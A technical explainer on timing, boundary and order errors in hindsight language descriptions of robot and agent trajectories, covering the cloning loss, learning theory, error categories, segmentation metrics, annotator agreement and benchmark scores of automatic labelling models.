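# Timing, boundary and order errors in descriptions of long agent trajectories

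## Learning from descriptions written after the behaviour

An instruction-following agent is a program that takes a request in ordinary language, such as "open the drawer", and uses current sensor readings to choose actions that carry it out. It may drive a robot arm, move through a simulated house or operate a computer. The agent's policy is the mapping from observations and requests to actions, and is now nearly always a neural network. Researchers have mostly trained such policies in two ways. In imitation learning, the policy learns to copy the actions of an expert demonstrating the task. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task itself and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the attempt.

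A third way is to record the behaviour first and then write an instruction that it would have satisfied. If a user tells a robot to fetch the cup and it picks up the sponge, the recording shows a failed attempt at the request, but it is a good demonstration of "pick up the sponge". Text written after the behaviour and paired with it for training is called a hindsight description. The writer can be a person or, increasingly, a vision-language model, which is a neural network that takes images and text and produces text.

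The first reason to learn from descriptions is that a reward teaches a beginner very little. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Group, 2020) works through the case of a human judge who only marks attempts as successes or failures. An agent that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 1,000 trials before the judge sees a success, and until then every verdict is the same. A verdict cannot carry more information than its entropy, which at that success rate is about a hundredth of a bit per trial.

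An agent can also learn from a description of a failed attempt. *Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that is asked to "turn right, walk to the kitchen" and ends up in the bedroom. From the description "turn right, walk to the bedroom", the agent can still learn what "turn right" and "walk to" mean. Once it has learned "kitchen" from another episode, it can combine what it has learned to follow the original request.

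### The training loss

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of an agent's observations and actions, $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$. A window is a stretch of it, from a start time $s$ to an end time $e$, that receives one description $l$. The usual way to learn from such a pair is behaviour cloning. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Language and Action*, a survey of language-conditioned robot manipulation, define it as supervised learning that minimises the difference between the policy's action and the recorded action at every state of a trajectory. With the description as an extra input, the loss for one window is

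$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;\, s, e, l) \;=\; -\sum_{t=s}^{e} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, l)$ is the probability that the policy, with network weights $\theta$, assigns to the recorded action $a_t$ at time $t$, given the observation $o_t$ and the description $l$. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the sum, which makes the recorded actions more likely, and uses no reward. Unlike the observation and the action, the description has no time index, so the same words are paired with every step from $s$ to $e$.

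Some versions divide the sum by the length of the window. This matters only across windows, because without the division a ten-second window has five times the weight of a two-second one.

In this example, a 12-second recording shows a robot arm at a desk with a drawer and a block. It contains four subtasks, which are steps of a longer task that each have their own natural instruction. The last column assumes 30 actions a second, the control rate of the simulated robot in *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019).

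| Time | Subtask | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 s | open the drawer | 120 |
| 4–7 s | pick up the block | 90 |
| 7–10 s | put the block in the drawer | 90 |
| 10–12 s | close the drawer | 60 |

With $s$ at 4 seconds, $e$ at 7 seconds and $l$ = "pick up the block", the loss has 90 terms. Each one raises the probability of one recorded arm movement, given what the camera showed at that instant and the words "pick up the block". After training on many such windows, the policy should respond to the words at desks that no recording shows, and a user should be able to ask for the steps in a new order. Allowing new orders is the main reason to cut recordings up. A single label for the full 12 seconds, such as "put the block away", would leave the policy to infer that the task includes opening the drawer. *RoboAtom* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-grained labels support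 the reuse and recombination of skills. It divides "put the cup into the drawer" the same way, into picking up the cup, opening the drawer and placing the cup inside.

### From play to language

The recordings need not come from the agent's own attempts. Lynch and colleagues used play data, which consists of long recordings of an operator freely handling objects, with no assigned task and no cuts between actions. Play takes little effort to collect because nobody has to reset the scene or mark where one action stops, and it is varied because operators follow their curiosity. Lynch and colleagues found that play covered 4.2 times as many regions of the space of possible interactions as expert demonstrations of 18 set tasks collected over the same amount of time.

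That first version used goal images, without any written descriptions. The method draws a random window of 32 steps, about one second, takes the window's last observation as the goal, and clones the actions that led there. The loss is the one above, with a goal image in place of $l$ and an average in place of the sum. Yao and colleagues liken the method to hindsight experience replay, a 2017 reinforcement-learning method that relabels a failed attempt with the state it reached. The approach is convenient because its labels are true by construction. Wherever a window starts and ends, its final frame is a state that its actions reached.

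A description written after the behaviour is not guaranteed to match it. In *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, Lynch and Sermanet (2020) paired windows of play with instructions that people wrote after watching them, so each label was a person's judgement. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that labels from a model are also judgements, because the outcome of a robot's attempt can be observed directly but the instruction it satisfied has to be inferred from the behaviour. They add that a vision-language model asked for a description will usually produce one even when the robot only moved by accident.

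### Descriptions as the only feedback

Nguyen and colleagues introduced Interactive Learning from Activity Description (ILIAD), a protocol for learning from descriptions. In each episode, the agent receives a request and acts until it stops or runs out of time. A teacher then looks at the whole execution $\hat e$ and returns a description $\hat d$. The agent stores the pair $(\hat e, \hat d)$ and updates its policy with the log-likelihood loss, summed over every state and action in $\hat e$, with $\hat d$ as the instruction. It gets no reward or demonstrations. The original request affects learning only by influencing what the agent does, and therefore what the teacher describes.

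Exploration remains a problem because an untrained agent wanders, and descriptions of wandering teach it little about the requests people make. ADEL, the algorithm Nguyen and colleagues built for the protocol, therefore starts by mixing the agent's own behaviour with that of an exploration policy, which can learn from unlabelled but sensible executions (for instance, paths without loops or collisions). The exploration policy's share shrinks as training goes on. Without any mixing, the success rate was 0.0% on one of their two tasks and 0.2% on the other.

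ADEL, which learns from descriptions of the agent's behaviour, did nearly as well as imitation learning on two tasks. In navigation through photorealistic houses, it fulfilled 31.9% of test requests. DAgger, an imitation method in which the teacher supplies the correct action at every state the agent visits, fulfilled 32.0%, and the better of two reinforcement-learning baselines fulfilled 20.5%. In the other task, editing words by writing regular expressions (text-matching patterns) from English requests, the figures were 89.0%, 93.0% and 0%, respectively. But ADEL needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach 30% validation success in navigation, whereas DAgger needed about 45,000 demonstrations.

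Nguyen and colleagues simulated a fairly careful teacher, using a model trained on human-written requests. When the agent's execution came close to the reference path, the teacher gave the human wording. Otherwise it gave only descriptions from which a second model could roughly reproduce the execution, or an empty string. The results therefore show that descriptions can replace rewards when the descriptions are good, but the experiments did not test a careless teacher.

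The word-editing task also shows how a true description can mislead. Suppose the agent turns "embolden" into "emboldec" with an expression that replaces every n with c. A teacher who sees only the two words may write "replace the last letter with c", which matches the outcome but not what the agent did. Cloning would then tie that description to the wrong expression. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by showing the teacher several word pairs from the same expression before asking for a description.

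### What the theory assumes about the teacher

For descriptions to teach anything about requests, the two have to mean the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues state this as a condition on probabilities: the teacher's distribution over descriptions of an execution, $P_T(d \mid e)$, should be close to $P^\star(d \mid e)$, the probability that $d$ would be a request which $e$ fulfils. A description error of any kind is a gap between the two. Their convergence proof sets the gap to zero. It also needs descriptions rich enough to tell actions apart, which a number $\sigma_{\min}$ measures; if two different actions always drew the same descriptions, $\sigma_{\min}$ would be zero and the guarantee would vanish. Under these conditions the agent's distribution over executions, averaged over $t$ rounds of training, comes within

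$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln |A|}{t}}$$

of the ideal one, where $|A|$ is the number of possible actions.

The proof covers executions of a single action. Nguyen and colleagues note that it also covers a longer sequence if the agent commits to all of it from the start state, because the sequence then counts as one action. Either way, the execution has no earlier or later part that a description could miss.

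Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire (2024), in *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback*, went further and bounded how fast such an agent can learn. In round $t$ the agent sees a context $c_t$ and an instruction $x_t$ and produces a response $y_t$, which may be a whole trajectory. The teacher then draws an instruction from a distribution $\mathbb{P}(X \mid y_t, c_t)$. The agent's regret over $T$ rounds is the total shortfall from the best responses available:

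$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( \max_{y} \mathbb{P}(x_t \mid y, c_t) - \mathbb{P}(x_t \mid y_t, c_t) \Big).$$

The first result is a discouraging lower bound on regret. Suppose there are $K$ possible responses and two instructions, A and B. The teacher labels nearly every response A or B with equal chance, but labels one response A slightly more often. The learner can find that response only by trying responses, and for any algorithm there is a problem of this kind in which regret over $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{KT}$. If responses are trajectories, $K$ is exponential in their length.

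Learning becomes feasible when the teacher's distribution has a simple structure, $\mathbb{P}(x \mid y, c) = f^\star(x)^\top g^\star(y, c)$, and the agent already knows $g^\star$. Here $f^\star$ and $g^\star$ turn instructions and responses into short vectors of length $d$. Misra and colleagues give an algorithm for this case, LORIL, whose regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$ and depends on $d$ and the complexity of the class of candidate $f$, but not on the number of responses. LORIL tries responses whose value is still uncertain. In two small experiments, it had 12.3% and 4.8% less regret than the next best method, although the second experiment, which used images and template sentences, did not satisfy the structural assumption.

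The teacher here is a fixed distribution that depends only on the response and the context. The agent sees samples from this distribution but never the probabilities. The distribution also defines success, since the best response to an instruction is the one the teacher would most probably label with it. If a teacher reliably wrote "open the drawer" under recordings of a closing drawer, closing the drawer would be the correct response to that instruction, with zero regret. The theory therefore cannot represent the teacher as wrong. It also cannot represent the teacher as right about a different moment, because the response $y$ is indivisible and has no start or end time for the teacher to choose. The stretch of behaviour being described has to be chosen before the theory applies.

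### Somebody has to choose the window

This does little harm in some applications, because the window described is the whole attempt. *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents with a goal that the run did achieve. The observations must support every factual claim in the goal, and two independent model judges must accept the run as a successful demonstration of it. Xu and colleagues also relabel complete failed attempts. Their policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a pretrained vision-language model that turns images and an instruction into actions. Their method combines relabelling with rewards. One query to a vision-language model writes the new instruction, and another scores each attempt against it. On a physical robot arm, this raised success from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, while the same reinforcement learning without relabelling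 reached 22%. Hindsight labels can also cover more than an end point. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026), a model writes instructions for the path that the agent took.

Long robot recordings have no such default, and current practice is to cut them into short segments. *LA4VLA* (2026) divides existing demonstrations into atomic segments, each with a low-level description of the movement, and obtains 33,000 training episodes. Wei and colleagues' collection is far larger, with 1.45 million trajectories totalling 16,882 hours. It contains 6.88 million segments, or nearly five per trajectory, which average just under nine seconds. Each has a skill category, a description, a start frame and an end frame. Careful human annotation cost about $100 per hour of video, which would have come to about $1.7 million for the full collection,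 so the group had people annotate a few executions of a task and used software to transfer the boundaries to the repeats.

In the cloning loss, the choice of $s$ and $e$ for each of those segments only determines which actions enter the sum. The loss then treats every action in the window as an instance of the description. Suppose the window for "pick up the block" starts at second 3 of the example recording instead of second 4. It now holds 120 actions, and the first 30 are the end of the pull on the drawer. Training on each of these 30 actions raises the probability that the robot will keep pulling when it faces a half-open drawer and has been asked to pick up the block.

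## What counts as a timing, boundary or order error

A description fits its window if everything it names happens inside the window in the stated order, and if everything the agent does inside the window is part of something the description names. In the 12-second desk recording, "pick up the block" fits seconds 4 to 7. Timing, boundary and order errors each break one or both of these conditions. The table gives an example of each from the same recording, in which the arm starts reaching for the block at second 4, closes its gripper on it at second 6 and has lifted it by second 7.

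| Error | Description | Window | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | "pick up the block" | 5–8 s | The window is one second late at both ends |
| Truncation | "pick up the block" | 4–6 s | The window ends before the lift |
| Spill-over | "pick up the block" | 4–8 s | The last second shows the arm carrying the block to the drawer |
| Wrongly merged actions | "pick up the block" | 4–10 s | The window holds two subtasks and the words name one |
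| Wrongly split action | "pick up the block", twice | 4–5.5 s and 5.5–7 s | Neither window holds the whole action |
| Order error | "pick up the block, open the drawer, put the block inside, close the drawer" | 0–12 s | The drawer opened before the arm picked up the block |
| Side behaviour | "pick up the block" | 4–7 s, while the elbow bumps the drawer | The words leave out the bump |

Offset, truncation and spill-over have sizes in seconds. Let the named action run from $s^*$ to $e^*$ and the window from $s$ to $e$. The errors at the two ends are

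$$\Delta_s = s - s^*, \qquad \Delta_e = e - e^*.$$

In a pure offset, both boundaries are wrong by the same amount in the same direction ($\Delta_s = \Delta_e \neq 0$). In truncation, the window starts too late ($\Delta_s > 0$) or ends too early ($\Delta_e < 0$). In spill-over, the window starts too early ($\Delta_s < 0$) or ends too late ($\Delta_e > 0$), and the extra time contains part of another action. A late offset therefore truncates the start of the action and may also spill over at the end.

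Offset needs its own name because one fault can move both the start and the end of a segment at once. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such a fault in DROID, one of the public collections they drew on for *RoboInter*, a suite of annotated data covering more than 230,000 robot recordings. The timestamps of the gripper's recorded path did not match those of the video, so someone labelling the video could mark exactly the right frames and still attach the words to movements from another moment. They corrected the offset by aligning the first gripper movement in the recorded path with the first in the video.

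A misplaced boundary often makes two segments wrong. Wei and colleagues instruct their annotation model to cover every frame exactly once, so each segment starts where the previous one ends. If the model puts a boundary at second 8 instead of second 7, the "pick up the block" segment includes a second of carrying that belongs to "put the block in the drawer".

In both spill-over and side behaviour, the description omits something that happens in the window. Moving a boundary removes spill-over, but the elbow bumps the drawer during the pick-up itself, so only a longer description would cover that side behaviour.

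Similar categories existed well before the current robot datasets. Ward (2005), in *A categorisation of performance errors in continuous context recognition*, used "underfill" for a prediction that misses the beginning or end of an event, and "overfill" for one that runs past the event. These correspond to truncation and spill-over. The documentation of ward-metrics, a software package for scoring such errors, lists separate categories for the start and the end of an event. This is useful because a window that misses half the reach and a window that misses the lift are both truncated but omit very different parts of the action.

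### Wrong time or wrong words

If the description for seconds 4 to 7 is "pick up the sponge", the window is correct but the content is wrong. No part of the recording shows a sponge, so moving the window would not help. This suggests a working test for timing and boundary errors, which is whether moving the window would fix them. A content error needs different words, and an order error within a single description needs the same words rearranged. Wei and colleagues make a similar distinction in their review instructions, where a boundary error cuts through a core event such as a grasp or puts it in the wrong segment, and naming the wrong item is a separate category.

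Under this test, the description "put the block in the drawer" for seconds 4 to 7 can count as either a timing error or a wrong label. The action occurs three seconds later, so the description is early, but it also misnames what the window shows. Ward avoids the ambiguity by scoring timing only for events that the prediction has at least partly found, which would exclude this case. The distinction makes no difference to behaviour cloning, because the loss contains only the recorded actions and the words, but it matters to whoever has to repair the data. If every label in a collection is three seconds early, one correction to the clock fixes them all, with no need to rewrite each label.

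### Coarser and finer descriptions

How much detail to give is a choice. "Put the block away in the drawer" fits all 12 seconds, while "reach for the block", "close the gripper on the block" and "lift the block" fit three short windows between seconds 4 and 7. The merged window in the table is wrong only because its description covers half of the window. "Pick up the block and put it in the drawer" would be correct for the same six seconds. The split action would also be correct if each half had its own description.

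Mixing two levels of detail in one dataset causes problems. Li and colleagues annotated their recordings twice, for different purposes. In the first pass, they marked when the gripper first touched an object and made clips around those contacts. In the second, they cut the recordings into primitive skills from a list of 15. When the robot stacks a green cup on a blue one, the first pass correctly yields one clip, because the gripper makes contact once, and the second correctly yields three: pick, transfer and place.

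To combine them, Li and colleagues joined the descriptions of every skill clip that overlapped the contact clip by more than a set threshold. This makes the levels of detail agree, but the threshold can create errors. The joined description omits a skill whose overlap is just below the threshold, even though part of it is in the clip, and includes the full description of one just above it, even if that skill's final moments fall outside the clip.

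The skill definitions also leave some room for disagreement. Placing covers moving the object to its target, releasing it and withdrawing the gripper, but the list also includes "move with object" for carrying something from one location to another. One careful annotator could therefore treat seconds 7 to 10 of the desk recording as one clip, while another could split them into two.

### Where one action starts and another stops

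Whether a window is early or late depends on the rule for where the action starts. Wei and colleagues start a new segment only when the dominant skill changes, and merge preparation, repositioning of the arm and transitions into a neighbouring segment. In WGO-Bench, an outside benchmark on which they also tested their annotation model, each segment is instead a completed manipulation event, and a new one should generally correspond to a visible change of state, such as an object picked up or a lid opened.

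Both rules divide the desk recording into the same four segments, but they give different results when a robot wipes a table and then a shelf with the same cloth. Wei and colleagues' rule, read strictly, gives one segment because the dominant skill is wiping throughout, while the state-change rule gives two because two surfaces have become clean. In practice, the annotations follow the skill rule less strictly than it is worded, since the same collection contains shopping tasks annotated as pick, pick, place, place, with a boundary between the two picks.

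Reaching is the most common hard case, since nearly every manipulation begins with it. Li and colleagues count it as part of picking up, so a pick starts when the gripper approaches the object and ends when the gripper holds it securely. Wei and colleagues also don't give reaching its own segment. The state-change criterion alone doesn't determine whether the approach belongs to the segment before it or the one after. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a tool that uses a vision-language model to cut recordings into subtasks. It defines a new event as starting when an object becomes held, is released or reaches a new location. Read literally, that puts the boundary at second 6 of the desk recording, when the gripper closes. Li and colleagues' rule puts it at second 4. The two boundaries differ by two seconds over a three-second action, but neither is an error.

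The correct start $s^*$ is therefore better treated as a range than as a point. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that some transitions have several reasonable boundaries, and they tell reviewers to check that each core event is in the right segment rather than apply a fixed tolerance in frames. Any boundary between seconds 4 and 6 keeps the pull on the drawer in one window and the grasp of the block in the next. By this standard, only a boundary outside that range is an error. Inconsistency is still a problem within the range if some recordings have the boundary at second 4 and others at second 6.

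How a failed first grasp is labelled depends on whether the robot ever held the object. Under Wei and colleagues' rules, a reviewer may split a pick into a failed attempt and a retry only if the frames clearly show the gripper opening, the object coming to rest on a surface, the gripper empty, and a later, distinct grasp. If the gripper misses the block at second 5 and grasps it at second 6, both tries belong to one "pick up the block" label. If the robot lifts the block, drops it and lifts it again, there are separate actions to label. A single "pick up the block" label for the whole episode would still describe the outcome correctly, but the drop would be side behaviour.

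Even that one pipeline treats pauses inconsistently. The instructions for the first, automatic pass are to merge idle frames into the nearest action. Under the later review instructions, an idle segment is valid, and the released data include such segments with no skill label.

The movements of two hands have a clear order when one ends before the other begins, but they can also overlap. If the left hand opens the drawer from second 0 to second 4 while the right hand picks up the block from second 2 to second 5, "open the drawer, then pick up the block" is defensible because the left hand started first, but "while" would be more accurate. Wei and colleagues label only the dominant active manipulation and ignore a hand that merely holds something steady, which forces everything into a single sequence. When both hands are active and neither dominates, two annotators can reasonably choose opposite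 orders, and comparing their labels will then show an order error even though neither made a mistake. It seems safest to use "order error" only for events that do not overlap in time.

### Measuring the errors

The standard measure of timing is temporal IoU, short for intersection over union. For a reference segment $G$ and a predicted segment $P$,

$$\mathrm{tIoU}(G, P) = \frac{|G \cap P|}{|G \cup P|},$$

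where the bars denote duration. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for segments that do not overlap. If the prediction has the right length $L$ but is off by $\delta$ seconds, with $\delta < L$, the two share $L - \delta$ seconds and together cover $L + \delta$, so

$$\mathrm{tIoU} = \frac{L - \delta}{L + \delta}.$$

Shifting a three-second action by one second gives an IoU of 2/4, or 0.5. The same shift of a ten-second action gives 9/11, or about 0.82. With the common pass mark of 0.7, the short action fails and the long one passes. A segment passes if the shift is at most 0.3/1.7, or about 18%, of its length. That allows about half a second for the three-second action, but more than ten seconds for a one-minute action. Wei and colleagues also warn that long segments can keep a high IoU despite large boundary offsets.

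Temporal IoU also gives the same score to a window one second early and a window one second late, and it ignores what the window contains. For "pick up the block", a window from 5 to 7 seconds, which misses half the reach, and a window from 4 to 6 seconds, which misses the lift, both score 0.67. So does a window from 4 to 8.5 seconds, which contains the entire action and 1.5 seconds of the next. A reviewer who checks only that the grasp is inside the window would accept the 5-to-7-second window, but it fails a 0.7 threshold.

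To score a whole recording, one option is to average. Wei and colleagues pair predictions with reference segments one to one, in order, so as to make the total IoU as large as possible, and divide that total by the number of reference segments. The result is the mean IoU, or mIoU. Another option is to count. A prediction is a true positive (TP) if it matches a reference segment with an IoU of at least the threshold. Unmatched predictions are false positives (FP) and unmatched reference segments are false negatives (FN). Then

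$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}.$$

Temporal F1 ignores the labels, while skill F1 also requires the skill categories to match. The IoU threshold makes the result pass or fail, so at a threshold of 0.7, an IoU of 0.69 counts the same as an IoU of zero.

The edit score deals with the sequence. It takes the predicted list of skills $S_P$ and the reference list $S_G$, collapses neighbouring repeats of the same skill into one, and counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other. This count is the Levenshtein distance $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$, and

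$$\mathrm{Edit} = 100\left(1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(S_P, S_G)}{\max(|S_P|, |S_G|)}\right).$$

The next table gives scores from 0 to 100 on all four measures for errors in the desk recording. The correct sequence is pull, pick, place, push in Wei and colleagues' skill categories, which use "pull" and "push" for sliding drawers.

| Error in the predicted labels | mIoU | Temporal F1 at 0.7 | Skill F1 at 0.7 | Edit |
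|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three inner boundaries one second late | 57.5 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Picking and placing merged into one "pick" | 62.5 | 57 | 57 | 75 |
| The pick split in half, both halves labelled "pick" | 87.5 | 67 | 67 | 100 |
| Labels of the first two windows swapped | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Block called a sponge, or a side behaviour left out | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the late boundaries, three of the four segments have an IoU of exactly 0.5, so lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 would raise both F1 scores from 25 to 100 without any change in the labels. The edit score is perfect throughout because it uses no timestamps. It is also unaffected by the split pick because it collapses repeats.

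In *Performance metrics for activity recognition*, Ward, Lukowicz and Gellersen (2011) made the related criticism that evaluation methods borrowed from other pattern-recognition problems failed to capture fragmentation, merging and timing offsets. An F1 score counts all three as errors but doesn't distinguish between them. Finding out which ones a dataset contains requires looking directly at the start and end errors.

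The last row of the table describes a limit of scoring categories instead of descriptions, which can also hide order errors. Wei and colleagues describe a task in which the robot picks up an apple before an orange in one recording and after it in another. The skill sequence is the same in both, so copying the descriptions from one recording to the other would put the fruit in the wrong order without changing any of the four scores. Their pipeline therefore checks descriptions against the video separately. When people judged the labels, a recording counted as correct only if every subtask had the right meaning and boundaries that matched the physical events.

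## How often human and machine labels are mistimed

All of these measures compare a label with a reference, which is usually another person's label. A low score can therefore mean that the label is wrong, or only that two people would have divided the recording differently.

### Where people put the boundaries

In a psychology task associated with Jeffrey Zacks and his colleagues, people watch a film and press a button whenever they think one meaningful unit of activity has ended and another has begun. *PTSD is associated with impaired event processing and memory for everyday events* describes a common way to score agreement between viewers. Researchers divide the film into one-second bins and calculate the share of viewers who pressed in each bin. They then correlate each viewer's presses with those shares and rescale the result to between 0 and 1, because some people press much more often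 than others.

People agree fairly well when marking event boundaries in films. In *Aging alters neural activity at event boundaries in the hippocampus*, agreement was 0.73 among 14 younger adults and 0.69 among 14 older ones. The younger viewers marked 82% of the 12 boundaries on which an earlier group had agreed most, and the older viewers marked 86%, so viewers missed even the clearest boundaries about one time in six. In *The limited reach of surprise*, at least 11 of 18 viewers marked each change of scene, and no more than four marked any other moment. But a scene change in a film usually brings a new location, which is a stronger cue than any from a robot arm working at one desk.

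People who mark boundaries live also mark them late. *The Hippocampal Film Editor* subtracted 0.9 seconds from every key press to allow for reaction time. An otherwise correct three-second window that is 0.9 seconds late has a temporal IoU of only 0.54 with the action it names. Annotators who can pause and rewind can probably avoid most of this lag.

Labelling an action is harder than marking a change, because it needs both a start and an end. *Trespassing the Boundaries* (Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues, 2017) collected five annotations of each of several actions in an unedited first-person video. The annotators knew only the name of the action. The average IoU between pairs of annotators was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.22. For two windows of equal length, an IoU of 0.63 corresponds to a shift of about 23% of that length, or 0.7 seconds for a three-second action. A pair of annotators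 with this average agreement would miss the common pass mark of 0.7 if one were scored against the other.

Different annotators then labelled the same actions using an explicit rule about the phases of an action. Their average IoU was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.11. This suggests that much of the original disagreement came from vague instructions rather than carelessness. But the improvement was marginal when Moltisanti and colleagues collected 45 labels of each kind from online workers for two of the actions.

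Published datasets also mark the boundaries of the same action inconsistently. Moltisanti and colleagues found two "cut pepper" segments in one dataset that lasted 3 and 80 seconds. In the short one, the person already holds the knife and cuts a single slice. The long one includes picking up the knife and slicing the whole pepper.

Dataset builders often set modest standards for agreement. In *GEB+* (2022), a dataset of videos with captioned event boundaries, at least five annotators saw each video. The paper reports very high consistency because over 92% of annotations had an F1 score above 0.4, averaged over tolerances from 0.2 to 1 second. *HD-EPIC* (2025), a dataset of first-person video, used at least three annotators per action and required an average IoU of at least 0.3. The printed formula includes each annotator's perfect overlap with their own answer. If it was applied as printed,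 three annotators whose windows did not overlap at all would each score 0.33 and pass.

### Disagreement without error

Some labels differ only in their level of detail, and current instructions for labelling robot video vary widely in how much detail they require. Suppose a robot moves a cup from one side of a table to the other. The prompt in *PerturBot* (2026) specifies four segments: grasp, lift, move and put down. Wei and colleagues would label a pick and a place. The pipeline in *From Foundation to Application* (2026) groups grasping, carrying and releasing into one subtask.

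If each of the four phases lasts one second and the pick and the place last two seconds each, the single four-second segment has an IoU of 0.25 with each phase and 0.5 with the pick and with the place. Scoring any of these annotations against another at a threshold of 0.7 gives an F1 of zero, even though every boundary is correct under its own annotation's rules.

Psychological evidence also suggests that a boundary only some people mark is often a weak one. In *The relationship between event boundary strength and pattern shifts*, one group marked boundaries in a film and an independent group rated the strength of each one. Boundaries that more people marked got higher ratings. The same paper cites earlier work in which people segmenting at coarse and fine levels put boundaries at matching times. An annotator who leaves out a weak boundary may simply be working at a coarser level.

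Annotators also have to choose between defensible answers when actions overlap in time. In *The EPIC-KITCHENS Dataset* (2020), which covers first-person kitchen videos, 24% of action segments overlap another one.

One solution is to accept several answers. Several people annotated each video in Kinetics-GEBD, the benchmark introduced in *Generic Event Boundary Detection* (2021). The benchmark compares a model's boundaries with each person's separately and keeps the highest F1 score, so a model gets full credit for matching any one annotator. The robot benchmarks discussed below use a single reference, so they count some reasonable alternatives as errors.

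### When the reference annotations disagree

Wei and colleagues sampled 20 trajectories from each combination of dataset and robot to check the boundaries that their software had transferred from human references to repeats of the same task. The result depended on whether the references for a task agreed on the sequence of skills.

| Human references for the task | Segments correctly divided | Recordings with no error |
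|---|---|---|
| Same sequence | 87.6% | 80.5% |
| Different sequences | 79.5% | 57.4% |

These figures describe the transferred labels, not the error rates of the people who made the references. References can differ because the robot took different steps in two executions or because two annotators interpreted the same steps differently. Only the second is a labelling inconsistency, but both make it harder for the software to match segments between recordings. Tasks with varied executions are probably harder to label even when annotators agree, so the 23-point gap does not isolate the effect of human disagreement.

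The errors also seem to cluster. If 12.4% of segments were wrong and the errors fell at random, only about 52% of five-segment recordings would have no errors. The check found no errors in 80.5% of recordings. The sampled recordings may have had fewer than five segments, but a bad reference would produce the same pattern, because its mistakes can pass to every repeat of the task. In response, Wei and colleagues rechecked the inconsistent tasks and standardised the references where the steps were the same. They require 85% accuracy for segments and 75% for whole recordings before they release data.

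### Machine labels on robot recordings

Wei and colleagues built RoboAtom-Bench, published in October 2026, to test automatic labelling. Experts reviewed 800 human-annotated recordings and kept 500, which contain 4,018 segments in total. A model receives the video and the task instruction, and must return the segments in order, with their times and skills. The next table gives models' scores on RoboAtom-Bench and on the robot recordings in WGO-Bench, an outside benchmark. Both F1 measures use a threshold of 0.7. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-4o are OpenAI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro is Google's, and the Qwen models are Alibaba's. Wei and colleagues trained the two RoboAtom-Anno models on their own annotations, starting from the Qwen models of the same sizes.

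| Model | mIoU | Temporal F1 | Skill F1 | Edit | WGO mIoU | WGO temporal F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 13.9 | 7.2 | 47.7 | 46.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 | 61.8 | 52.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 | 63.4 | 41.9 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.4 | 20.1 | 10.9 | 56.6 | 51.3 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.6 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 28.7 | 12.8 | 1.7 |
| RoboAtom-Anno-9B | 55.1 | 41.0 | 30.1 | 76.7 | 61.7 | 48.3 |
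| RoboAtom-Anno-27B | 56.4 | 43.2 | 33.8 | 76.8 | 66.0 | 49.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the general models on RoboAtom-Bench, scored 63.4 on the edit score but 28.0 on temporal F1. Wei and colleagues conclude that such models can recover the order of skills while missing the exact boundaries. This is plausible, because temporal F1 ignores skill labels and is still much lower. But the size of the gap is misleading, because the edit score averages over recordings, whereas F1 pools all the segments. The 100 longest recordings count for a fifth of the edit score but contain 57% of the segments, so F1 gives more weight to long recordings, which are the hardest.

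An edit score of 63.4 is not very high either, since it corresponds to nearly two corrections on a five-step recording. The score also does not show whether the steps were missing, wrong or out of order.

Models may also get part of the sequence right while making little use of the video. *RoboChrono* (2026), another benchmark of real robot recordings, tested five open-weight models with and without the images. Removing the images reduced accuracy at recognising the current action by 22.1 percentage points, but at predicting the next action by only 0.7 points. A model that is told the task is to put a cup in a drawer can guess most of the steps. Since RoboAtom-Bench supplies the task instruction, a run without the video would show how much of the edit score comes from guessing.

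### Too many segments, then too few

GPT-4o, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B predicted too many segments on short recordings and too few on long ones. They predicted 1.48 to 1.70 times the true number on recordings with one to four segments, and 0.51 to 0.65 times the true number on recordings with nine or more. In the cases that Wei and colleagues inspected, the models had split single actions in short recordings and merged successive actions in long ones.

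| | Short recordings | Long recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of recording | 13 s | 99 s |
| True segments per recording | 2.1 | 23.0 |
| Predicted segments per recording | 3.0–3.5 | 12–15 |
| True seconds per segment | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Predicted seconds per segment | 3.8–4.3 | 6.6–8.5 |

The last three rows are calculated from the reported counts and lengths, assuming that the predictions cover the whole recording. The true segments are shorter in the long recordings, but the predicted ones are longer. A different convention about how finely to divide a recording can't explain this on its own, because a model that always used coarse segments would predict too few in recordings of every length.

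RoboAtom-Anno does better, but it still struggles with long recordings. The 9B model's skill F1 fell from 71.1 on short recordings to 43.7 on medium ones and 17.3 on long ones. It predicted 0.99 times the true number of segments in total, but splits in some recordings could have cancelled out merges in others.

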